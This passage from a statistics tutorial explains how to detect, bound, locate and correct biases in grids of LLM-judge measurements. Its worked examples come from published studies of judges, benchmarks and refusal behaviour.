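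In the running example, a typical grid has 20 measured shifts spread around 2 points as a bell curve would predict. With one-sided p-values, the Bonferroni version supports at least one positive cell, Fisher's version at least five, and the sign version at least eight. All three lower bounds are correct, but the true number is 20. Fisher's version would need about 700 items per cell to support the claim that more than half the cells in a typical grid are positive.

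### Detectable but impossible to locate

A grid can contain clear evidence of several effects without showing which cells have them. Suppose ten of the 20 cells have a true shift of 2 points, equal to one standard error, and the other ten have none. Even a researcher who knew this could do no better than label every cell with an observed shift above 1 point as affected and the rest as unaffected, and 31% of the labels would be wrong because the observed shifts in the two groups overlap heavily.

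Adding more cells doesn't help identify which ones are affected. With 100 independent cells, half of them affected, the true pooled shift would be 1 point and its estimate would have a standard error of 0.2 points, so the test would almost always detect it. But about 31 of the 100 cells would still be mislabeled. Each new cell adds evidence about the average shift but not about the shift in any other cell, so locating the effects takes more items per cell.

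Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a harder version, with a very large number of tests and effects in only a small fraction of them. They showed that no method can detect the effects for some combinations of effect size and frequency, while detection is possible for others. Researchers can also estimate the individual effects for only some of the combinations where detection is possible.

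Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give formulas for how large effects must be to be detected and located. Suppose a fraction N^(−ϑ) of N tests have real effects, each of √(2r ln N) standard errors. For ϑ between 1/2 and 3/4, a researcher can detect that some effects exist when r exceeds ϑ − 1/2. Finding most of them requires r above ϑ, and finding all of them without error requires r above (1 + √(1 − ϑ))². If a million tests include about 250 real effects, ϑ is 0.6. A researcher could then detect that effects exist if they are above about 1.7 standard errors, locate most of them above 4.1, and locate all of them without error above 8.6. These formulas are limits for very large N, so they are rough guides for a million tests and not usable for 20.

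*Higher criticism*, the method in the 2004 paper, extends the count of significant cells. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist is proud of 11 significant results among 250 tests, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism compares the observed and expected counts at many significance levels instead of only 0.05. It takes the largest excess and uses a stricter threshold to account for having searched many levels. It works well when a few cells have effects and many others have none. When many cells have very weak effects, a test that adds them up should be much more powerful, according to *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021).

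### Naming cells and their directions

*Closed testing* can identify individual cells with effects and bound the number of effects in the same analysis. It tests every combination of cells, and a cell counts as having an effect only if every combination containing it is significant. Holm's method is closed testing with a Bonferroni test for each combination.

Heller and Solari illustrate the procedure with a trial of 1,260 breast cancer patients, divided into four subgroups by age and hormone receptor level. Adding tamoxifen to two other drugs changed three-year disease-free survival as follows.

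| Subgroup | Change in survival, points | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50, low receptor level | +16.3 | 0.040 |
| 50 or over, low receptor level | −11.3 | 0.102 |
| Under 50, high receptor level | −4.7 | 0.445 |
| 50 or over, high receptor level | −15.1 | 0.007 |

Four subgroups form 15 combinations, and each subgroup belongs to eight of them. All eight that contain the older, high-receptor group are significant, so under this procedure we can conclude that adding tamoxifen made survival worse in that group. The younger, low-receptor group is significant alone, but its combination with the older, low-receptor group has p = 0.081, so we can't confirm the benefit.

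A two-sided p-value doesn't show the direction of a difference. Dror and colleagues compared two systems for labelling parts of speech, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages and reported a lower bound of 16 on the number of languages where one outperforms the other. But MIMICK scored higher in only 13, and CHAR→TAG was better in three of the six languages where the difference remained significant after Holm correction. The 16 is therefore a minimum number of languages in which the systems differ, not a number of wins for either.

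Heller and Solari's method gives separate bounds for each direction. It tests each cell in the direction that its data favor, doubles the one-sided p-value to correct for that choice, and then applies closed testing. A variant that doesn't separate zero effects from negative ones gives tighter bounds. Heller and Solari applied it to 56 schools that had tried a calendar with shorter, more frequent breaks. With 95% confidence, the calendar raised achievement in at least ten schools and failed to raise it in at least three. The method could identify only four of the schools individually, all with a positive effect. It assumes independent results, and Heller and Solari describe extending it to general dependence as an open problem.

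### Biases that cancel

If some judges become stricter and others more lenient, the average shift can be close to zero even though every judge reacts. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both signed and absolute bias. It tests whether 24 language models, half American and half Chinese, refuse requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. Versions of the same request differ in nationality, language, or whether a person or an AI agent asks for help.

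For each model, let b be the number of requests that it refused only in the altered version and c the number that it refused only in the original. The signed measure is

(b − c) / (b + c).

The signed score runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when changes go both ways equally often. Averaging it over models detects a bias they share. When an AI agent asked for help in shifting power, 71 to 76% of the changed verdicts moved towards refusal, and the average score was clearly positive, between 0.42 and 0.53.

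The unsigned measure is the absolute value of the same fraction, so opposite biases can't cancel. But it's positive by chance even in an unbiased model, because changes rarely split exactly in half. With four changes, fair coin flips split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. They split 3–1 in one direction or the other 50% of the time, which gives 0.5, and 4–0 the remaining 12.5%, which gives 1. The average is

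0.375 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.375.

With 36 changes, as in an average cell of the running example, the chance average of the unsigned measure is 0.13. Testing the measure against zero would therefore find bias in nearly any set of models, most easily if they all had few changes. Martorell and colleagues subtract the chance average for each model's number of changes, then use a t-test across models to check whether the mean excess is above zero.

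To look for geopolitical bias, they swapped the nationalities of the user and the person or group affected, with one from the American side and the other from the Chinese side. On requests that shift power, the unsigned measure exceeded its chance value by 0.14, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.19. Pairs of neutral countries are a useful check on the correction because their labels are arbitrary, so the excess should be zero. It was −0.004.

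The direction of the bias was less consistent. For requests to take power from someone without gaining any, models refused less often when the target was on the American side (q = 0.021, where q is the p-value after Benjamini–Hochberg correction). For requests to take power for oneself, the unsigned bias was significant (q = 0.005), but the shared direction was not (q = 0.093). Models may be biased in different directions on these requests, although a weak shared bias is also possible.

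The cancellation is clearer across languages. Average refusal rates across eight languages differed by at most 5 points for any type of request. Within a single model, the gap between the most and least refused languages was well above chance, but the ranking of languages was barely consistent across models. Some gap would appear by chance even if language had no effect, so Martorell and colleagues estimated its chance value by shuffling each model's eight verdicts on a request among the languages.

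The excess over chance shows that bias exists but understates its size. Suppose half the judges in a grid have a true shift of +4 points and half −4, each with 36 discordant items. Their signed measures are about +0.33 and −0.33, which average to zero. The unsigned measure averages slightly above 0.33, but subtracting the 0.13 expected by chance leaves an excess of about 0.20. A significant excess, like a rejection of the global null, doesn't show which models are biased.

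### Do two cells really differ?

Researchers often conclude that two judges differ because one has a significant shift and the other doesn't. Suppose two cells in the running example measure +5 and +3 points, each with a standard error of 2. Their p-values are 0.012 and 0.13. The difference between them is only 2 points, and if the cells are independent its standard error is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points,

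so the p-value for the difference is 0.48. This comparison is an *interaction test*. If both judges grade the same items, the researcher should subtract one judge's score of +1, 0 or −1 from the other's on every item and calculate the standard error from those differences, which accounts for the correlation.

Cells with the same true shift often differ in whether they reach significance. If two independent cells each have 17% power, exactly one is significant 28% of the time, and at 50% power this happens half the time. *Analyzing Families of Experiments in SE* (2018), a survey of related software-engineering experiments, found that 15% of the groups of experiments it covered compared results side by side to look for factors that change an effect. According to the survey, such comparisons can't separate real differences from natural variation.

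PowerBench contains a good example of the right comparison. More capable models were more biased against AI agents on requests that shift power (q = 0.010), but there was no significant trend on control requests (q = 0.55). Martorell and colleagues tested the difference between the two trends directly, and it was not significant (p = 0.094), so the results don't establish that the trend is specific to power. The control trend was also harder to detect because there were only 192 control requests, compared with 504 power-shifting ones.

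Interaction tests need more data than tests of single cells. In the running example, the minimum detectable difference between two cells' shifts is 7.9 points, compared with 5.6 points for one cell's shift. If one judge had a true shift of 4 points and the other had none, the interaction test would detect the difference only 29% of the time.

*Cochran's Q* tests whether the shifts of all K cells are equal. With measured shifts dᵢ and a precision-weighted average d̄, it is

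Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / SEᵢ².

If the true shifts are equal and the cells are independent, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four breast cancer subgroups, Q is about 11.4 on three degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.01. The effects probably differ, but the treatment could either help some subgroups and harm others or help them all by different amounts. An older test for effects in opposite directions gave p = 0.088, and a newer one that Heller and Solari use gave p = 0.040.

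Q has low power in a grid of weak cells. With 20 cells, it averages 19 when the true shifts are equal and is significant above 30.1. Suppose the true shifts have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, so that most are between 0 and 4. Q would be significant only about 19% of the time. A standard deviation of 2 points would raise the power to about 72%, but around one cell in six would then have a true shift in the opposite direction. If every pair of cells has positively correlated errors, as can happen when judges share items, power is even lower because the measured shifts lie closer together than they would if the errors were independent.

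A non-significant Q is therefore weak evidence that an effect is the same everywhere. Cochrane warns that an average can mislead when some effects are beneficial and others harmful, and suggests adding a *prediction interval*, which gives a range for the true effect in an individual study. Suppose the pooled shift is 2 points and the true shifts have an estimated standard deviation of 1.5. With 20 independent cells, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.8 to 3.2 points, but the prediction interval for a new cell is −1.4 to +5.4. The average is clearly positive, but the effect could plausibly be negative for the next judge. For a cell already in the grid, a shrinkage estimate is more informative because it also uses that cell's own data.

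## Can a flaw in the measurement push every cell the same way?

A measurement flaw could still be the cause when most cells in a grid lean one way, the pooled shift is clearly positive, and a permutation test rules out chance. A program that misreads one kind of answer, or a rating scale that is too short, can move every cell in the same direction.

### What averaging can't remove

Write the measured shift in cell i as

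dᵢ = δᵢ + β + εᵢ,

where δᵢ is the true shift, β is a bias common to all cells and εᵢ is noise. Over K independent cells with standard error s, the average measured shift has a standard error of s/√K, but its expected value is the average true shift plus β. More cells shrink the noise and leave β as it was. If the bias varies between cells, the variation averages out but the mean bias remains.

Suppose no cell has a true shift, the bias β is 1 point, and each cell has the 2-point standard error of the running example. With K cells, the pooled shift is then on average √K/2 standard errors from zero. It is significant 8% of the time with one cell, 61% with 20 cells and 99% with 72. The sign test is less sensitive to the bias, but is still significant 38% of the time with 20 cells and 91% with 72. Larger cells have the same problem. A test on a single cell of about 9,400 items would detect the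 1-point bias 80% of the time.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks scored by LLM judges. Part of the error in such a benchmark comes from a judge's bias for or against a particular system, and adding test items does not reduce it. Adding judges does, because different judges have different biases, but any bias they all share stays in the average however many judges there are.

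### Twelve labels that all lowered approval

A 2026 experiment on code review examined whether LLMs judge each other by reputation. Three LLMs decided whether to merge a piece of code or test it first. The code stayed the same, and only a line naming the AI system that had submitted it changed. A test took 3 minutes, and merging a bug lost 2 hours. The analysis used 63 pieces of code, each in a clean and a buggy version, and measured the probability that the reviewer assigned to merging.

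The names came from 12 model families. With gpt-oss-120b as the reviewer, the average for every family was lower than with no label. Twelve fair coins all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005, so a naive sign test would seem to show that this reviewer is biased against other systems because of their reputations.

The label with the largest penalty, 20 points, was "an external assistant", which names no system and has no reputation. Any attribution seems to have made this reviewer more cautious. The sign test also ignores the baseline that all 12 families share, but fixing that would not help much, because the problem is in how the result is explained.

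If the baseline were "an external assistant", all 12 families would do better than the baseline, and the same sign test would give p = 0.0005 in the opposite direction. That result would also be inconclusive, because the word "external" may itself suggest an outsider. Comparing the names with each other is more informative. The reviewer was easiest on OpenAI's names and hardest on Gemma's, where 34 of 126 decisions switched from merging to testing.

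Results from another reviewer, Qwen3.6-27B, show how much the effect of having a label can vary. The table gives the change in its probability of merging, in percentage points, with the surrounding instructions written in each of three languages. The placebo labels are meaningless names.

| Language | Placebo label, against no label | Recognised names, against no label | Recognised names, against placebo |
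|---|---|---|---|
| English | +7.7 | +10.0 | +2.3 |
| Polish | −2.1 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| Chinese | −3.1 | +1.5 | +4.6 |

A researcher who tested only in English would have found a large apparent benefit from recognised names, but more than three-quarters of it was an artefact of having any name at all. In Polish, recognised names seem to hurt until you subtract this placebo effect.

### Control cells

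A cell with placebo labels is an example of a *control cell*, a cell whose treatment resembles the real one except in the feature under study. The control cell's shift estimates β, and subtracting it from the other cells' shifts removes the bias they share with it.

The leniency grid of Gupta and colleagues compares three notices about consequences with a one-line prompt, so its shifts include any effect of a longer prompt with an urgent heading. A fourth notice with the same heading and length, but about something irrelevant such as the file format, would have separated that effect from the effect of mentioning consequences. For a judge that compares pairs of answers, a simple control is to show it the same answer twice. Any preference must then come from the position of the answers or from noise.

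Control cells are noisy too. If all the treatments share one control, an error in it moves every corrected shift, just as an error in a shared baseline does. Using several different controls makes this less likely and also shows whether one of them has an unintended effect.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a control to the claim that judges prefer their own answers. A judge may wrongly vote for its own answer because the question is hard, and it might make the same mistake with another model's answer. The paper therefore compares the judge's votes when it evaluates itself with its votes when it evaluates another model. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained significant. Those findings accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference, so the ones that lost significance were mostly small.

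### Scales that run out of room

A rating scale can make an effect look larger for weak answers than for strong ones when it is actually the same for both. Suppose a notice raises a judge's impression of every answer by 1 point, on a scale from 1 to 5. Weak answers all go from 3 to 4. Half the strong answers go from 4 to 5, but the other half are already at 5 and can't go higher, so the average for strong answers rises only half a point, from 4.5 to 5.

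The measured effect is 1 point for weak answers and 0.5 for strong ones. The *difference-in-differences*, the change in one group minus the change in another, would be 0.5 points, so the notice would appear to favor weak answers. If 20 judges rated the same answers on the same scale, all 20 would probably show this pattern, and a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.000002.

Rounding can do the same thing in the middle of a scale. Suppose each of two labels raises a judge's impression by 0.4, starting from 3.0. Either label alone gives 3.4, which the judge rounds to 3. Both together give 3.8, which it rounds to 4. Each label seems to have no effect alone, but together they seem to raise the score by a full point.

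Judges can also differ in which parts of a scale they use. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners. A judge gives 0 to a response that maintains boundaries and higher scores to responses that don't. Each effect is the treatment score minus the control score. The researchers fixed their tests in advance, then repeated them all with a second judge.

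| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the control condition | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Average score over all turns | 0.600 | 1.259 |
| Significant cells out of 24 | 22 | 12 |

Judge B rarely gave a 0, so its scale effectively started higher. This raised the control scores most for the chatbots that Judge A had scored lowest, and their effects shrank or changed sign. Both Claude models had negative effects on all three dimensions under Judge B. The likely cause is that Judge B applied a rubric clause written for one group of behaviors to all of them. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98), so *CoMPASS* relies on the ranking and treats the effect sizes as specific to Judge A.

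Researchers can check whether a limit of the scale explains their result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that judges shown a previous score tended to give lower ratings. Many baseline ratings were close to the maximum of 5, so they had more room to fall than to rise. But for judge-task combinations with baselines away from the maximum, the average shift was still −0.227 (interval −0.343 to −0.098), so the scale's limit can't be the whole explanation.

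Another check is a *Tobit model*, which treats a rating at either end of the scale as a limit that the true value may lie beyond, and estimates the effect on an unlimited underlying scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy, used one and found no evidence that a ceiling had hidden an effect. The method depends on assumptions about the unobserved part of the scale. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference‐in‐differences with ordinal data*, instead express the effect as a change in the probability of each response, which avoids assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

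*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model that estimates both the spacing between ratings and each judge's severity. It warns that treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers is an error that more data cannot fix.

### Faults in the software

A single software setting can affect every judge. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study of whether judges detect made-up answers in Turkish and English. The same limit on output length applied to the judges, which needed only a short verdict, and to the models that wrote the answers. It cut one model's made-up answers to a few words, which produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. Every judge that read the truncated answers would have had the same problem, so agreement between judges would not have revealed it. Reading a few dozen items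 probably would have.

A flaw can also hide an effect. In Temkit's study of how earlier verdicts influence a judge, the first version of the program that extracted answers recognised "no" more readily than "yes". It missed some "yes" answers at baseline, so the baseline rate of "no" was too high. According to Temkit, this made the differences from baseline look smaller. With a corrected program, the average effect on the same 75,898 responses grew from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations.

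That explanation doesn't fit the paper's printed formula, because under that formula a baseline rate of "no" that was too high should on balance have made the average more negative.

The corrected program still could not read 7.09% of responses, and the analysis left them out. Because the average shift is only about 5 points, those responses could change the result. The effect would have been −0.025 if they had all gone against it and −0.32 if they had all gone with it. An effect of −0.025 is 2.33 standard errors from zero if the 8,387 scores are independent, but less than one standard error from zero after adjusting for the design effect of shared items.

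### When the judge is the measuring instrument

In the leniency grid, the judges are the subject of the study, so a change in their verdicts is the result. Other grids compare models or prompts and use a judge only to score the answers, so a change in the judge's verdicts matters only if the quality of the answers changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard formula for a judge that labels answers correct or incorrect. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The share of answers it passes is

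p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (1 − q₀) + Jθ,

where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. A perfect judge has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has J = 0.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the term (1 − q₀) cancels and the measured shift is J times the true one. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, J is 0.7, so a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.4. These errors therefore make a real effect harder to detect, but they don't create an apparent effect when the true difference is zero.

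A false effect appears when the errors differ between conditions. Suppose 60% of answers are correct with or without the treatment. The treatment makes answers sound more confident, so the judge's specificity falls from 80% to 75%. The share of answers it passes then rises from 62% to 64%, even though accuracy hasn't changed. If this happened in all 20 cells of the running example, the pooled test would be significant 99% of the time.

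Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Rao and Callison-Burch compared five judges with human labels on seven sets of graded ratings. In 31 of the 35 comparisons, the judge was stricter than the humans on average. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. These results show that judges can share a bias and confirm each other's mistakes, although a constant strictness would cancel out in a shift.

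*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found another bias that LLM judges share. Their ratings of a model's behavior agreed with the model's self-description, while human ratings of the same answers did not. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with answer length (0.87) than human ratings did (0.44). According to the paper, the usual precautions, such as using several judges and reversing the order of answers, do not remove a bias that all the judges share.

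### Why high agreement with humans isn't enough

Researchers often check a judge against human ratings, report high agreement, and then run their tests on the judge's scores. Agreement mostly depends on whether the judge separates good answers from bad ones, so it may be little help in assessing how the judge measures a small difference between conditions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLMs that grade essays, found correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 for all the judges. But correlations ignore whether a judge's scores are high or low overall, so they could not reveal the audit's largest effect. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human both preferred the refined version of a program in nearly all of 20 pairs, but the gap was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores. With only one human rater, it isn't clear which of them was wrong.

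In Arawjo's simulations, the practice produced too many false positives when the tests used raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was "almost perfect".

Reducing a judge's random error can make a false difference more likely to reach significance, because any bias that remains is easier to detect. Suppose 300 items have the same average quality in two conditions, and the judge rates one condition 0.1 points too high. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each condition, and the true difference between conditions has a standard deviation of 0.5 across items. If the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with the human scores is about 0.71 and the false difference is significant 21% of the time. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the correlation rises to about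 0.96 and the false difference is significant 75% of the time.

Arawjo also gives an example with a real judge whose agreement with humans was "substantial". The imagined researchers use several judges, a separate validation set and two human raters, and still get a highly significant but false result.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses a small number of human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. The judge scores every item, and humans score a random subset under both conditions. The corrected shift is

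human shift on labelled items + λ × (judge's shift on the other items − judge's shift on labelled items).

The human labels keep the estimate centred on the right value, and the judge's scores on the other items make it more precise. The weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts the human scores, and at λ = 0 the judge's scores are not used. Suppose humans label 50 of a cell's 300 items and find no shift, while the judge's scores shift by +2.0 points on those 50 and +2.4 on the other 250. With λ = 1, the corrected shift is 0 + (2.4 − 2.0) = 0.4 points.

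Arawjo's evalstats package applies PPI to nine common tests, including versions of the Wilcoxon test, and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, the squared correlation between human and judge scores, ρ², should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worth using, and a judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use.

The correction greatly reduces power. Suppose humans label 50 items in each of the running example's 20 cells, or 1,000 of the 6,000 items, and their verdicts have the same discordant share of 12%. The labels alone give a pooled standard error of 1.1 points. Adding the judge lowers it to 1.0 if ρ² is 0.2, and to 0.9 if ρ² is 0.4. For a shift, ρ² must measure agreement on changes between conditions, which may be lower than agreement on single scores. With ρ² at 0.4, the power to detect a true shift of 2 points is about 61%. The judge's uncorrected scores give 99%, but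 that figure is only useful if the judge has no bias.

For questions with a known answer, researchers can check a judge without new human labels. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested judges on answers known to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the judge's prompt also included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The gap more than doubled, so the same answers could produce effects of very different sizes depending on the prompt.

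### How a shared calibration can reverse a comparison

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula for a judge's pass rate to get the true share of correct answers:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J.

It needs estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Estimates measured once can be reused everywhere only if the judge has the same error rates on every model and condition. In this made-up example, model B is better than model A, and the judge also catches a larger share of B's wrong answers than of A's.

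| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 65% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's specificity | 50% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 68% | 66% |
| Corrected with the model's own calibration | 60% | 65% |
| Both corrected with A's calibration | 60% | 53% |

B's raw score is 2 points below A's. Correcting both models with A's calibration divides that gap by J = 0.3, so B appears to be almost 7 points behind when it is actually 5 points ahead. Adding test items would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias.

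Fiedler found such a reversal with real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives the true accuracies. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. The gap was similar with a second judge. A comparison with a shared calibration gave a confidently negative difference on biology, where the true difference was positive. The two models' values of J were closer on mathematics, but Mistral Large's raw scores still gave a difference of −4.6 points when the true difference was +0.3.

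In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared calibration gave more biased estimates than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals contained the true value less often. A version of PPI with separate labels for each model stayed close to the intended 95% coverage. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. The interval for the difference must include zero before a calibration is shared, but this isn't sufficient, because with few labels the interval may include zero even when the difference is large enough to matter.

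A researcher can easily make the same mistake in a grid by calibrating the judge only on baseline answers and then applying the correction to every treatment. This assumes that the treatment hasn't changed the judge's errors. If it has, the correction can enlarge the bias in every cell at once.

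## How should items, cells and repeats be divided?

A larger grid can make a small shift easier to detect, but it can't fix a biased measurement. The improvement depends on whether the researcher uses the extra judge calls to add judges, add items or repeat the same questions, because each choice reduces a different kind of noise.

### Four kinds of noise

Suppose M judges each grade N items at baseline and under one treatment, and give R answers per item in each condition. Each cell is then one judge with its own baseline, and the variance of the pooled shift is

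σ²_judge / M + σ²_item / N + σ²_pair / (M × N) + σ²_repeat / (M × N × R).

- σ²_judge measures how much the true shift varies between judges.
- σ²_item measures how much items vary in the part of their response that all judges share. It is large if a notice softens every judge's verdict on some responses and hardens it on others.
- σ²_pair measures responses peculiar to one judge on one item.
- σ²_repeat measures the randomness in one treatment answer minus one baseline answer, when the judge and item stay the same.

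Judge strictness and item difficulty don't appear, because they cancel when every judge grades every item in both conditions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show the same for psychology experiments in which people respond to a set of stimuli under two conditions. A researcher making claims only about the judges tested can also drop the first term.

The last three variances, in squared percentage points, add up to about 10,000 times the discordant share. In the running example the sum is 1,200. Dividing it by 300 gives a variance of 4, and so the standard error of 2 points for one cell.

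### Four ways to spend 12,000 calls

With a separate judge in each cell, the running example takes 20 × 300 × 2 = 12,000 calls. In the first of three possible cases, judges differ widely in how they react. In the second, they react alike but items differ. In the third, most of the noise comes from random answers.

| Variance, squared points | Judges differ | Items differ | Answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
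| σ²_judge | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| σ²_item | 12 | 600 | 12 |
| σ²_pair | 288 | 200 | 88 |
| σ²_repeat | 900 | 400 | 1,100 |

The next table gives the standard error of the pooled shift, in points, for four ways of spending the same budget.

| Judges × items × answers | Judges differ | Items differ | Answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1,200 × 1 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 20 × 300 × 1 | 0.83 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
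| 60 × 100 × 1 | 0.68 | 2.47 | 0.57 |
| 20 × 75 × 4 | 0.98 | 2.87 | 0.64 |

Sixty judges are best in the first world and five are best in the second. In the third, the choice between judges and items hardly matters. With one answer per item, the best number of judges is

M = √(calls per condition × σ²_judge / σ²_item),

which gives about 67, 2 and 11 judges in the three worlds. These numbers assume independent judges, and two would be too few for a claim about judges in general.

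Asking four times is never the best choice in the table. At a fixed budget, M × N × R is constant, so the last term is the same for every split. More repeats leave fewer items, which makes the item and pair terms larger. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the same rule for choosing between items and repeated calls, but adds an exception for noise that falls with the square of the number of repeats. Such noise can arise in measures built from squares or products of rates, such as agreement between two wordings.

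A test with known answers supports the rule. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of estimating a model's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with a fixed number of calls. One plan added new questions first and switched to new prompt wordings only after using all 200 available questions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that plan's. With more calls, the plan had about half the error of one that used every question once and then stopped.

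Giving judges better instructions can save more calls than any way of dividing them among items, cells and repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured how reliably judges' scores separate AI systems. On MT-Bench items, reaching a conventional standard of reliability took 18 judges with a generic rubric, but three with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers.

### More cells on the same items

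Suppose all judges have the same true shift, and the correlation between two judges' shifts on the same items is 0.1, so σ²_item is 120. With 300 items, the standard error falls from 2.0 points with one judge to 1.06 with five and 0.76 with 20. It is still 0.66 with 100 judges, and adding more can't bring it below √(120/300) = 0.63. Using 20 judges on 600 items would give 0.54, with two-fifths as many judgments as 100 judges on 300 items.

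With these 300 items, the power to detect a true shift of 1 point therefore cannot exceed 35%, no matter how many judges grade them.

Adding conditions that share a baseline has a similar limit, but here repeated baseline answers help. Suppose five judges each see 300 items under four notices, and all the noise comes from random answers. With one baseline answer per item, the standard error of the pooled shift is 0.71 points. Four baseline answers per item lower it to 0.45 points but raise the number of calls from 7,500 to 12,000. Using the extra calls for new items instead would lower it only to 0.56 points. The additional baseline answers also reduce the correlation between a judge's shifts under different notices from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes a count of signs less misleading.

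### When repeated answers are worth the cost

Repeats are also useful when new items are scarce or expensive, for example because experts have to write or label them. How much they help depends on how much of the noise comes from randomness in the answers (prediction noise) rather than from the choice of items (data noise).

Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for pairs of models on tests with correct answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference must be about 8 points to be significant in a paired comparison with one answer per problem. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

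The gap is larger on SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software. Wang's companion table gives these average standard errors for the difference between two models:

| Benchmark | Tasks | One answer per task | Data noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.9 points | 0.22 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.5 points | 0.25 points |

Data noise is low partly because models of similar overall ability tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for judges' verdicts.

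For judges, the share of verdicts that change on repetition equals σ²_repeat, apart from the units, if that share is the same in both conditions. The judges Lukassen and colleagues tested changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts, so at 12% discordance, prediction noise would make up between one-sixth and three-quarters of a cell's noise. In a 300-item cell, asking the judge about each item four times in each condition would lower the minimum detectable effect from 5.6 points to 3.7 if 9% of verdicts change, but only to 5.2 if 2% do. Using four times as many items instead would lower it to 2.8 in both cases.

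Miller shows that collecting more answers per question has diminishing returns. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Token probabilities can remove prediction noise with a single call. If a judge replies immediately with "safe" or "unsafe", the researcher can record the probability it gave to "unsafe" instead of the word it produced. This is well worth doing when the model's provider reveals the probabilities. It doesn't work for a judge that reasons before its verdict, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which is random.

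Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, as a way to reduce noise with less computation. In the same example, a temperature of zero turns a 60% chance of "yes" into a certain "yes" and a 40% chance into a certain "no". The answers become repeatable, but the variance between questions triples. Wang found the same tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Averaging repeated answers could have removed much of the noise at 0.8, but not at 0.2.

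Each repeat also has to be a new response from the model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that relayed calls to the models cached their replies, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies. This would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent. Logging each response's identifier revealed the problem.

### Estimating the terms from a pilot

A small pilot can show which term dominates. Five judges who grade 50 items twice under each of two conditions need 1,000 calls. The steps are:

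1. Average the shares of verdicts that change on repetition in the two conditions. This gives σ²_repeat.
2. For each judge and item, subtract the average baseline answer from the average treatment answer. The average covariance of these differences between pairs of judges, across items, gives σ²_item.
3. Take the variance of the differences across items within each judge, average it over judges, and subtract σ²_item and half of σ²_repeat. The remainder is σ²_pair.
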